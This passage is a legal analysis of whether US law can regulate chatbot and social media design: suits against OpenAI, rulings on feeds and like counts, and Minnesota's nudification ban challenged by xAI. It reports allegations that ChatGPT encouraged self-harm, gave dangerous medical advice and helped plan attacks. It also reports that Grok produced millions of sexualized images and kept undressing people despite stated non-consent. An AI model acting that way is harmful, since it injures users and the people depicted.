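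| Allegation | Kind | What a court would examine |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not check ages | Design | The sign-up process |
| Memory stored a psychological profile of a child | Design | The memory settings and stored data |
| Nothing interrupted very long sessions | Design | The clock |
| The company did not hand a dangerous conversation to a human | Design if it had no such procedure; hybrid if the procedure failed | The procedure, then the conversation |
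| The chatbot seemed human | Hybrid | Partly the interface, but mostly the replies |
| The chatbot encouraged delusions or self-harm | Content | The replies |
| The chatbot gave dangerous medical advice | Content | The replies |

Garcia (2025) made the allegation about memory in her Senate testimony. Long sessions matter because some plaintiffs say their delusions grew with extended use. A time limit is the easiest of these safeguards to separate from content, but a plaintiff would still have to show that one would have prevented the injury.

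The medical cases are the hardest to present as design cases. In July 2026 a Florida pastor alleged that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT had allegedly designed for reducing her medication, arguing that it was in effect practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. OpenAI could cite the Ninth Circuit's decision protecting the publisher of the mushroom guide. The parents could answer that ChatGPT allegedly planned treatment for one patient, as a doctor does, rather than giving everyone the same information, as a guide does.

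Volokh worries about letting juries judge content. He told Bloomberg Government that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and that a jury should not decide whether this was unreasonable. Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, replied that a chatbot's output does not communicate any person's thoughts. He called it repugnant to suggest that a minor has a constitutional right to sexual grooming by a machine.

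The duty to involve a human is at issue in litigation over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that in October 2026 a widow told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company from her claim that ChatGPT helped plan the attack. A duty to warn the police or a possible victim would not restrict the chatbot's replies, but it would require the company to monitor what users type.

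### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit appears to be the first of its kind by a state against the company, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and also claims negligence and failure to warn, according to Yona's *Florida Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman Over Violence Linked to Chatbots*. OpenAI responded that it has safeguards for young users and monitoring tools for their parents.

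Some of the allegations concern content. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide. Other allegations concern design. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, says that ChatGPT causes behavioral addiction and collects minors' data without meaningful parental oversight.

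Florida's central claim is that OpenAI hid known risks and marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children. People at the company made the statements about safety, so a court can judge them without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. The First Amendment also gives much less protection to false or misleading advertising than to other speech. Florida would still need to use the chatbot's replies as evidence that the product was unsafe, but it would not be asking the court to penalize OpenAI for the replies themselves. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to model their cases on Florida's.

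Florida is asking the court to order much more than honest marketing. In September 2026 it asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from third parties, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A ban on minors would apply regardless of what the chatbot said, but it would also stop teenagers from using ChatGPT for help with algebra. OpenAI could therefore assert its users' right to receive information, as Conway allowed Character Technologies to do, and the Florida court might then have to decide whether the output is speech.

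## Default settings and engagement features in court

Legislatures regulated social media features before they turned to chatbots, and judges have ruled on many of those features individually. These rulings are the best available evidence on whether design rules survive in court. Most were decisions on a company or trade group's request for a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues. In those cases the judges were predicting who would win, and appeals could change several of the results.

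Most of the rulings concern two statutes. California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024, restricts personalized feeds for minors, limits notifications and sets defaults that parents can change. Arkansas's Act 901 of 2025 prohibits features that cause certain harms. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged both.

| Feature | Law | Court and date | Content-based or neutral | Outcome | Reason |
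|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Arkansas Act 901 | Federal trial court, Arkansas, December 2025 | Not decided; little or no burden on speech | Clause blocked, but a rule against these features alone is probably valid | Users could still easily reach the same posts |
| Likes, shares and comments | Arkansas Act 901 | Same ruling | Assumed neutral | Clause blocked | A ban would burden users who are not addicted |
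| Like counts hidden by default | California SB 976 | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | Content-based | Blocked | It forbids platforms to state a particular fact |
| Accounts private by default | California SB 976 | Same ruling | Neutral | Not blocked | It limits who sees a post, whatever the post says |
| Personalized feeds | California SB 976 | Federal trial court, San Jose, August 2026 | Not decided; feeds found not expressive | Not blocked; companies appealing | The feeds only reflect users' own interests |
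| Timing of notifications | State injury law | Federal trial court, Northern California, 2023 | Not decided; treated as protected speech | Claims dismissed | A limit would change when and how much platforms publish |
| Accounts on platforms with "addictive features" | Florida HB 3 | Eleventh Circuit, November 2025 | Neutral | In force during appeal | The definition refers to features, not topics |

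### Infinite scroll and social feedback

One clause of Act 901 barred platforms from using any design, algorithm or feature that they knew, or should have known, caused a user to become addicted to the platform. Judge Timothy Brooks assumed the clause was content-neutral, applied intermediate scrutiny and blocked it. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas, 2025) considers how the clause would affect particular features.

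Brooks thought infinite scroll could "hardly be considered expressive". Replacing it with a "load more" button would also give users a natural place to stop, as the state wanted. He took the same view of autoplay. He listed other features that a state could probably regulate, including filters that alter people's appearance, data collection, and hard-to-find "delete account" buttons.

Likes, shares and comments are more habit-forming. They provide what psychologists call intermittent variable rewards, because a user can't predict when likes will arrive or how many there will be. Some critics therefore compare them to slot machines. But every like comes from another person, and Brooks reasoned that banning these features because they addict some users would burden the speech of the many others who use them without harm.

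Ranking algorithms posed a similar problem. Even a feed that shows the newest posts first rewards users unpredictably, because some posts are more interesting than others. Brooks compared a ban on all ranking to a rule that libraries must shelve their books at random. Act 901 banned only addictive algorithms, but Arkansas did not dispute that a platform would have to withdraw a feature from everyone if it addicted even one user. The Act therefore burdened far more speech than necessary.

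In a footnote, Brooks suggested that a state might be able to prohibit algorithms that mainly track how long people watch, because users could follow the topics they like instead. He added that requiring users to opt in to addictive features would burden speech less than banning them, which supports default settings over prohibitions. He still blocked the entire clause, despite his comments on infinite scroll. A statute that named only infinite scroll and autoplay would be a better test. NetChoice reports that the same court blocked a companion law, Act 900, in April 2026.

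### Like counts and private accounts

SB 976 required platforms to hide the number of likes and shares on posts in minors' feeds, and to make minors' accounts private so that only people connected to a child could see or answer the child's posts. Both rules were meant to make platforms less addictive, and a parent could switch off either one. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), a Ninth Circuit panel nevertheless held that the like-count rule was probably unconstitutional and the private-account rule probably valid.

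The like-count rule differed because whether a platform broke it depended on the message in the platform's description of a post, which made the rule content-based. A platform could show a minor the post, and could presumably mention that other people had reacted to it, but could not give the number. Under strict scrutiny, California had to use the least restrictive means of protecting minors' mental health. Nelson held that it had not, because it could have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters for like counts, or taught children and parents about them. Appeals courts usually send that analysis back to the trial judge, but Nelson thought a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision about another California law dictated the answer.

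NetChoice argued that the private-account rule also deserved strict scrutiny because it treated speakers differently, allowing a child's friends but not strangers to respond to a post. Nelson replied that a distinction between speakers is suspect only if it reflects a preference for some content. NetChoice had conceded that a friend could send the child the same message as a stranger. Because the rule applied regardless of what anyone said, it faced only intermediate scrutiny.

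The rule passed that test without much evidence. Nelson reasoned that children with private accounts cannot shape their habits to win a worldwide audience's approval, and that this "logically serves" the goal of reducing screen time and habit-forming use. NetChoice objected that children could still talk to strangers on other services, and that the rule covered every minor regardless of why they used the platform. Nelson accepted that the fit was imperfect but thought it close enough.

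The classification largely decided both outcomes. California could have encouraged families to choose private accounts and encouraged filters for like counts, but only strict scrutiny requires a state to prefer such alternatives. The outcomes did not depend on how much speech each rule removed, even though a private account keeps a teenager's posts from the public and a hidden like count removes only one number.

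The classification of like counts is debatable, because the rule hid the same kind of number on every post regardless of subject, and the trial judge had upheld it. But the Ninth Circuit's reasoning binds federal trial courts in California, where several leading AI companies are based. A California law is more likely to survive a challenge if it limits who can see something than if it forbids a company to state a fact.

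### Personalized feeds

The same Ninth Circuit panel did not decide whether California may restrict feeds. SB 976 prohibits platforms from using information about a minor or the minor's device to choose posts for that minor, unless a parent consents. Minors can still search for posts and follow accounts. Nelson described a spectrum of feeds, from those that express a platform's own message to those that only give users what their behavior suggests they want. He held that NetChoice could not bring this claim for its members, because a court would have to examine each company's algorithm separately. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued on their own behalf.

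Judge Edward Davila ruled against the companies on August 5, 2026. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) explains how they build their feeds. Each company first removes or demotes material that breaks its written standards, such as hate speech. Software then ranks what is left. Meta's software, for example, estimates the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combines these estimates into a single score. The companies argued that the finished feed conveys a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting.

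Davila accepted that a company expresses a moral judgment when it excludes hate speech. But he held that ranking posts by predicted interest expresses nothing, because the company decides only to show users whatever they will probably like and lets the software work out what that is. A feed full of cat videos, for example, does not mean anyone at the company thinks cats are good. To Davila, it made no difference that engineers had chosen engagement as the software's goal. He also rejected the argument that the law denied minors information, since they could find the same videos by searching.

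The judge did not need to choose a level of scrutiny because he had found no expression to protect. For the same reason, he let stand a default limit of one hour a day on minors' use of personalized feeds, which YouTube had challenged separately. He cautioned that further evidence could still show that these provisions are unconstitutional. Later in August he refused to block them while the companies appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

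Commentators disagree about the ruling. EPIC (2026), whose brief Davila cited, welcomed it. The group says the companies had tried to blur the difference between moderation, which is clearly expressive, and software that maximizes engagement regardless of content. Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) that the Supreme Court in *Moody* had only postponed the question of algorithmic recommendations, and that Justice Barrett had raised it without exploring it, so neither gave Davila much reason to deny protection. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, added that the ruling hurts minors' ability to "efficiently view lawful content".

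Masnick is right that *Moody* left the question open, but the platforms had to show that their feeds were expressive, so this doesn't help them much. Calvert's objection is stronger, because a child can search only for things the child already knows about. If Brooks was right to compare unranked posts to a library with its books in random order, a rule that makes speech much harder to find burdens readers even when all of it remains available. Davila's brief answer on users' rights therefore seems the weakest part of his order.

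### Notifications

Platforms have had more success defending their notifications. In the federal litigation over social media injuries to young people, plaintiffs complained about the timing and clustering of notifications. According to the Congressional Research Service, the trial court dismissed those claims where the notifications concerned the platforms' own content. It reasoned that holding a company liable for the frequency of its notifications would require it to change "when and how much" it publishes. The court saw no such problem with holding platforms liable for failing to provide a way to report child sexual abuse material.

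Davila reached a similar result in 2024, when he blocked SB 976's limits on notifying minors at night and during school hours. California did not appeal. Parents could have lifted those limits, so a court may block a default setting even when parents can change it.

Some limits on notifications may still be valid. New York requires certain platforms to switch off minors' notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent consents. That rule applies regardless of a notification's content, so the state could compare it to the limit on concert volume that the Supreme Court upheld in *Ward*.

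Platforms can also face liability for their features without a special statute. California and other states are suing Meta over features that allegedly addict children. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June 2026 to end the case before trial. The Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta’s Attempt* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal in August in which Meta relied on Section 230, and that the trial was due to start that week.

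### Florida's list of addictive features

Florida adopted a stricter rule than California, and it has so far survived in court. HB 3 bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. It covers platforms that use at least one "addictive feature" listed in the statute, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, livestreaming, push notifications or like counts.

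The Eleventh Circuit (2025) suspended a trial judge's injunction against Florida's law on November 25, so the state can enforce it during the appeal. The majority considered the law content-neutral because its list describes how a platform works, not what people discuss on it. Another reason, quoted by CBS News, was that the law covers only platforms with "significant usage by children and young teens". The ruling is not final. Calvert (2026) points out in *Restricting Minors’ Access to Social Media* that the judges split two to one and found only that the law is "likely" valid.

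The Ninth Circuit would not let California hide like counts. Florida allows platforms to display them and uses them only as one of the listed features that identify which platforms its law covers. A platform can avoid the law by dropping every listed feature, so Florida still pressures platforms to change their design, but it does not forbid any particular statement. This makes the law easier to defend in court, but it also restricts children's speech more, since a child who cannot open an account loses much more than one who cannot see how many people liked a post.

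### Exemptions for news and sports

A carefully written design rule can fail because of how the statute defines the services it covers. A trial court treated Virginia's one-hour limit on social media as content-based because the law exempts news, sports and entertainment. The court also objected that the exemption for material the site chooses favored that material over users' posts.

Utah's law required platforms to disable autoplay, endless scroll and push notifications for minors. Although these are concrete design rules, a trial court found the law's coverage definition content-based because it distinguished sites where people "interact socially" from sites for news, sports, shopping and games.

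Appeals courts have been more willing to accept such definitions. The Eleventh Circuit accepted a Florida definition similar to Utah's. The Ninth Circuit accepted the definition in SB 976 because it covers sites with personalized feeds whether or not they are social. NetChoice also challenged that law's exemption for sites where users only buy, sell or post reviews. Judge Nelson called this a close question but upheld the exemption, comparing it to solicitation rules, which the Supreme Court treats as content-neutral even though an official has to read the speech to tell whether it is solicitation.

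A definition that refers to children can also lead judges to treat a law as content-based. Ohio's law covered sites that children could reasonably be expected to visit, and an opinion in the Sixth Circuit case treated the law as content-based because officials would have to look at each site's subject matter. The Ninth Circuit thought a similar definition in California's Age-Appropriate Design Code might be content-based for some services but not others.

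Legislators can avoid most of these problems by defining coverage through technical features and exempting no subjects, but the resulting law is broader. Nelson listed ESPN, chess.com and Airbnb among the sites that SB 976 might conceivably cover, even though few parents worry that Airbnb is addictive for their children.

### Duties defined by psychological harm

Other laws fail because the duty they impose depends on how a user feels or reacts. The leading example is the Age-Appropriate Design Code, which banned "materially detrimental" uses of children's data. It also banned "dark patterns", designs that trick or manipulate people into choices, if a company had reason to know that they would lead a child to do something similarly detrimental.

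The Ninth Circuit ruled on the code on March 12, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports that NetChoice failed to show it would probably defeat the code's age-estimation requirement. But the court held that the provisions about harm were probably too vague. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judges considered the risk of subjective enforcement "particularly high", because whether a company had broken the law could depend on the company's effect on any single child.

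Brooks had made a related criticism of Act 901, which also covered features that cause eating disorders, suicide attempts or drug purchases. He wrote that the forbidden results were clear enough, but the law gave platforms no standard of conduct. Whether a feature was legal depended on the sensitivities of some unknown user and on what a judge or jury thought the platform should have known about them. He compared the law to a Cincinnati ordinance, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1971, that barred groups on the sidewalk from annoying passersby.

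A duty to prevent harm can also become content-based. Brooks gave the example of a platform that recommends videos based on past searches. The platform would have to treat a search for a suicide method differently from a search for cats, solely because of its subject.

Brooks thought the part of Act 901 about exposing minors to material that promotes suicide was probably not vague, because it identified both the conduct and the material. But identifying the material made the rule content-based, and it failed strict scrutiny.

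SB 976 largely avoids this dilemma. NetChoice argued that the term "addictive feed" was loaded and gave officials no standard to apply. Nelson replied that the statute defines the term by the information a feed uses, so nobody has to determine whether a particular feed addicts anyone. A legislature can describe psychological harm in its findings without making the legal duty depend on it.

### Applying the rulings to chatbots

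As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a statute that governs chatbot settings. The predictions below are inferences from the social media cases. They assume that a court would treat a chatbot conversation as involving the company's or the user's speech.

A state could cite Davila's order against that assumption. Like a company that runs a feed, a company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking leaves the software to determine what will interest them. But a chatbot writes new sentences instead of arranging existing posts. Davila's answer to users, that they could search for the same videos, would also fail for chatbots, because nobody can search for a reply that the chatbot never wrote.

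A rule requiring chatbots to keep memory off by default for children most closely resembles the private-account default. It applies whatever the child and the chatbot discuss, and it leaves the chatbot free to answer any question. The rule would probably face intermediate scrutiny and survive, especially if a parent could turn memory on.

The best argument against it comes from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records in their marketing without the doctors' consent. Davila distinguished *Sorrell* because a drug company has a message to tailor and, in his view, a feed does not. A chatbot's reply looks more like a drug company's sales pitch than a feed, since memory helps shape its words.

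**Break reminders.** A pause after a set time gives the user a place to stop, as a "load more" button does, without removing any content. A court could reasonably treat it like a ban on infinite scroll. A reminder with state-prescribed wording is harder to defend because it is compelled speech, like a warning label. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by requiring a pause and letting the company decide what to display.

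Some companion chatbots contact users who have not written to them. A ban on such messages would be legally risky because the company's own system composes them and they often arrive as notifications. The company could cite the injury litigation, in which the court protected notifications about platforms' own content. California's limits on notifications at night and during school hours failed even though parents could lift them. A state would have a better chance of defending a ban if it let users opt in themselves, as Brooks suggested for addictive features.

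A ban on chatbots claiming to be human is an output rule, and by the Ninth Circuit's reasoning on "like" counts it is content-based, because it forbids a particular statement. It might survive anyway, since a company has little legitimate interest in deceiving its customers about what they are talking to. The main difficulty is fiction, because a teenager who asks a chatbot to play a detective expects it to claim to be one. A rule that applied only when a user sincerely asks whether the chatbot is human would be much easier to defend.

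**Limits on flattery** are the most likely to fail, because an official would have to judge the praise in each reply, and a court might find such a rule content-based and vague. A legislature could instead prohibit companies from training chatbots for minors to maximize conversation length or user approval. An inspector could check the training records without reading any replies, and the state could cite Davila's view that choosing engagement as a goal is not expressive. But training affects every reply, so companies would argue that the rule changes what their chatbots say. The Ninth Circuit has not yet reviewed Davila's reasoning.

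The definition of a chatbot matters for all five rules. California's SB 243 excludes customer-service bots, which the state could defend by citing the Ninth Circuit's decision on commercial sites. The law's exclusion for video-game bots is harder to defend because it depends on which subjects the bot can discuss. Exempting every bot that works only inside a game would avoid naming those subjects, but it would also exempt a game character that encouraged a child to self-harm.

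## Banning a capability: the Minnesota nudification law

Minnesota has gone further than the laws on default settings by banning a function outright. A 2026 statute, HF 1606, bars companies from offering tools that make realistic fake nudes of real people. The state defends the law as a rule about what a product may do. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool creates and edits images, argues in *X.AI v. Ellison* that the law restricts speech.

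### What HF 1606 prohibits

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video so that it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must also be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe that the intimate part belongs" to that person.

The statute takes its list of intimate parts from another Minnesota law. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* quotes the list: the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast "of a human being". An image can therefore violate the law without showing anyone fully naked.

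The duties fall on companies, not on the people who use their tools. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user nudify an image with it, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise such a service. The law exempts tools that require "technical skill", meaning that a human creator must contribute substantial technological or artistic skill and judgment. An artist can therefore use Photoshop to make an image that Grok may not generate.

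The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a service that nudified a thousand photographs could owe up to $500 million. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

### What legislators heard about the harm

Three women told a Minnesota House committee in February 2026 that a man they knew and trusted had made fake pornographic images of them and dozens of other women. One of them, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt. Another, Molly Kelly, said a 12-year-old could make such a picture of a classmate while walking between classes. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office recounts their testimony in the state's main brief, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

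In March, RAINN, an organization that works against sexual violence, told legislators that a new tool on a prominent social media site had produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. These figures match those in a January 2026 study of Grok by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X, and used AI to help classify them.

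The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results. The group counted 12,995 of the 20,000 images, or 65 percent, as sexualized and applied that share to the full total. By the same arithmetic, the figure for children must rest on only about 100 sampled images, so it is much less certain. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that at least 41 percent of posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.

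Neither estimate counts violations of HF 1606. Some of the images may show invented people, or people who asked for them, and software can't reliably identify those cases from the finished picture alone. But even a small fraction of 3 million images would be a serious problem, and xAI concedes that the state has a legitimate interest in preventing the spread of fake nudes made without consent.

### From signature to suspension

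Minnesota's legislature passed HF 1606 by a combined vote of 197 to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7, 2026. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law was due to take effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank of the federal trial court in Minnesota denied the request in a two-page order on July 31, reasoning that xAI's delay of nearly three months suggested the harm was not immediate. The law took effect the next day.

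The US Justice Department then filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge but took no position on whether Frank should block the law in the meantime (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, Frank denied a preliminary injunction, finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favored the state. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later (MPR News, 2026, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*). The state's motion to dismiss will require him to address them.

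xAI appealed the same day, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while it considers the appeal. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relied on a report by CBS Minnesota. The judges may have thought that xAI would probably win on free speech, or they may simply have cared less than Frank did about its delay. In February, the same court had held a 16-month delay against a challenger to Minnesota's election deepfake law, but xAI had waited less than three months. As of early December, the suspension appears to remain in place, and no court has decided whether HF 1606 violates the First Amendment.

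### The two sides' arguments

xAI calls the statute "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The state answers that it regulates only "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature".

| Issue | xAI's argument | Minnesota's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the law regulates | The content of images that users create | A feature of a tool |
| Whose rights are at stake | A company can raise its users' rights when a law is overbroad | xAI bans and sues users who nudify people, so it can't speak for them |
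| Images without nudity | The law covers shirtless men and people in swimwear | People photographed in their clothes did not choose to appear in a swimsuit |
| Satire, art, science and medicine | The law makes no exception for them | Parody is not realistic, and people can make other images by hand |
| Consent | The law bans images that the subject wants | The subject can pose for a real photograph |
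| Fault | A company is liable even if it forbids nudification and enforces its rule | xAI knows that people misuse its tool and can switch the feature off |
| Alternatives | Existing laws already punish people who share fake nudes | Those laws apply only after someone has made the image |

The state's lawyers argue persuasively that the alternatives are inadequate because they respond to fake nudes without stopping people from making them. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish the images, but more than half of victims don't know who made them, according to RAINN's testimony. Platforms also can't remove an image until someone finds it.

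The state's argument about users' rights is weaker. xAI emphasizes the rights of users who want a picture of a shirtless politician, and it shares an interest with them, though it clearly has none in common with someone who digitally undresses a classmate.

### Is nudification a feature?

Minnesota relies on the software cases, including *Corley* and *Defense Distributed*. Its brief cites *Defense Distributed* to argue that files for printing guns are not expressive, although the Third Circuit never decided that. The statute's exemption for technical skill gives the state a better argument. It lets a skilled artist make the same image, so the law's application depends partly on how someone made the image. Sunstein gives the same reason for treating a ban on deepfakes as content-neutral.

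To find the banned feature in Grok, an inspector would have to upload a photograph of a clothed person, ask for a change, and decide whether the result showed an intimate part and whether a reasonable person would believe it. They couldn't find it by reading the code, because a model uses much the same abilities to realistically replace a shirt with bare skin as to replace a jacket with a sweater. HF 1606 is therefore a hybrid rule. It is worded as a limit on tools, but a tool breaks it only when an image it makes shows an intimate part believably.

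The copyright law in *Corley* applied regardless of a film's subject, but HF 1606 depends on what an image shows. It allows a tool to edit a photo so that a person appears in a sweater, but not so that they appear nude. A court applying *Reed* would therefore probably consider it content-based.

Minnesota's second argument for neutrality is that the law, like restrictions on nude dancing, is meant to prevent harm and not to suppress ideas. The Supreme Court has held that nudity is not inherently expressive, and courts have upheld those restrictions as measures against crime around the clubs. But the harm of a fake nude comes from what the picture shows, while crime around a club is a separate consequence of the dancing.

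A content-based law can still survive, as the state's ban on sharing real intimate images did in *State v. Casillas* (2020). But that law applied only to people who intentionally shared an image and knew or should have known that the person in it did not consent, and HF 1606 contains neither limit.

Minnesota's strongest defense may be that xAI challenged the law on its face. Many of the law's applications are plainly valid, such as to obscene images or sexual images of identifiable children. Under *Moody*, xAI has to show that the invalid applications are substantial compared with the valid ones. The state points out that xAI has given no figures for the lawful images it says the law forbids. Even if Frank finds the law content-based, he could uphold it for now and let xAI challenge particular applications later.

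### The missing consent exception

The statute applies even if the person in the picture agreed. The state's lawyers say this is a minor restriction, because an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. They compare this to *Green*, in which the court rejected the example of a teacher who wanted to break a DVD's encryption to show clips in class, because the teacher could use an ordinary player.

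That answer doesn't work for every use. Suppose an online shop lets a customer upload a photograph of herself in jeans and see how she would look in a swimsuit she hasn't bought. She couldn't take that picture herself. Using the tool requires no skill, and the realistic result would show her inner thighs, which the original did not. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office agrees in its brief that the law applies when a tool puts a fully clothed person in a speedo. On that reading, the shop would break the law with every such customer, even though each wanted the picture.

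The state's answers on satire are inconsistent. Its lawyers say parody is fully exempt because nobody would take it for fact. But they also say xAI's example of a politician as a shirtless strongman is acceptable if the user makes it without an automatic tool, a condition that would be unnecessary if parody were exempt. According to Gizmodo, xAI's other examples include Governor J.D. Pritzker of Illinois and former governor Chris Christie of New Jersey as sumo wrestlers. Few people would think the two men had really taken up sumo, but some might believe the picture showed their actual bodies, and the statute's test concerns only the body.

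A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought HF 1606 was easier to defend than California's law on election deepfakes, because that law restricted political speech. Most fake nudes are not political speech, but the sumo picture is.

### What must the company know?

HF 1606 imposes strict liability, so the state does not have to prove that the company intended the violation, knew about it or was careless. A company with excellent filters can still owe a penalty if one user gets around them. xAI could argue that a company doesn't "allow" what it is trying to prevent, but the statute doesn't define that word and contains no defense for reasonable precautions.

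In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff (2026) thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable. The problem goes back to *Smith v. California*, which concerned a bookseller's liability for books he had not read. Like a bookseller facing that liability, an AI company that might owe $500,000 for one mistake has a reason to be overcautious and refuse any edit that involves skin.

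Unlike a bookseller, who can't read every book in the shop, an AI company can have software check every image before the user sees it. Minnesota uses xAI's figures to argue that the company knows what is happening. In a lawsuit against a user, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. xAI offers these numbers as evidence that it enforces its rules, but the state considers them evidence of how much abuse xAI's tool makes possible.

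But as with defamation, knowing that a tool sometimes produces unlawful images isn't the same as knowing that a particular image is unlawful. A law that required knowledge of each image would hardly ever apply. Requiring recklessness would be a workable compromise. A company would be liable if, for example, its own tests showed that simple prompts got past its filters and it released the tool anyway.

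### How xAI changed Grok

xAI changed Grok in response to the law before any court ruled on whether the law was valid. The company told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and that moderation of image-editing prompts from the state had risen by more than 10 percent, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). Minnesota cites xAI's ability to do this as evidence that the law targets a feature the company can switch off. But if xAI disables the feature by moderating requests, it has to judge what each picture would show, which supports its view that the rule concerns content.

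The 10 percent figure is hard to interpret. xAI's policies already prohibited nudifying real people, so the extra moderation may have stopped harmful edits that its filters used to miss. It may also have stopped lawful edits, such as pictures of people at the beach. xAI would have to publish a sample of the refused prompts, or let outsiders test the filter, before anyone could tell.

Earlier tests are a reason not to rely on the company's description alone. X introduced the editing feature on December 29, 2025, limited it to paying users on January 9, and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14, according to Newswav. Grok's separate app reportedly still undressed people in photographs afterward, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January with photographs of themselves and colleagues,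 it still produced sexualized images for most of their prompts, even when they said the person had not consented. These tests preceded the changes in Minnesota, and no outsider appears to have published a test of Grok since those changes.

### The European ban

According to the European Commission, the European Union's ban on nudification apps began to apply on December 2, 2026. EU legislators added it to the AI Act, the union's main law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The ban covers intimate images made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The AI Act's maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Minnesota's penalties have no overall limit because they grow with every use.

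A company challenging the European ban would face a different test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression but allows laws to limit it. A court asks whether the limit has a clear legal basis, leaves the core of the right intact and serves a recognized aim. It then asks whether the measure is suitable and necessary for that aim, and whether its burden is proportionate to its benefit. The court doesn't first have to classify the law as content-based or content-neutral, so it matters much less whether the law restricts a feature or an image.

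European judges also weigh the victim's rights directly against the speaker's. Privacy and dignity are rights under the charter, whereas in an American case the state must prove that the victim's privacy is a strong enough interest to justify restricting speech. European governments may also have a duty to protect victims. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had violated a 12-year-old boy's right to privacy because its law provided no way to identify the person who had posted a sexual advertisement in his name.

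Proportionality still sets limits. In *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU's highest court upheld a rule that in practice requires large platforms to filter uploads for copyright violations, relying on its safeguards for lawful material. The court warned that a filter unable to distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. A law like HF 1606 would probably be hard to defend at the necessity stage of the proportionality test, because a ban with a consent exception would protect victims almost as well without affecting the swimsuit shop.

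### Two ways to redraft the rule

Minnesota could openly write an output rule, such as "A company may not knowingly or recklessly allow its service to make a realistic image of an identifiable person's bare genitals, buttocks or female breasts without that person's consent."

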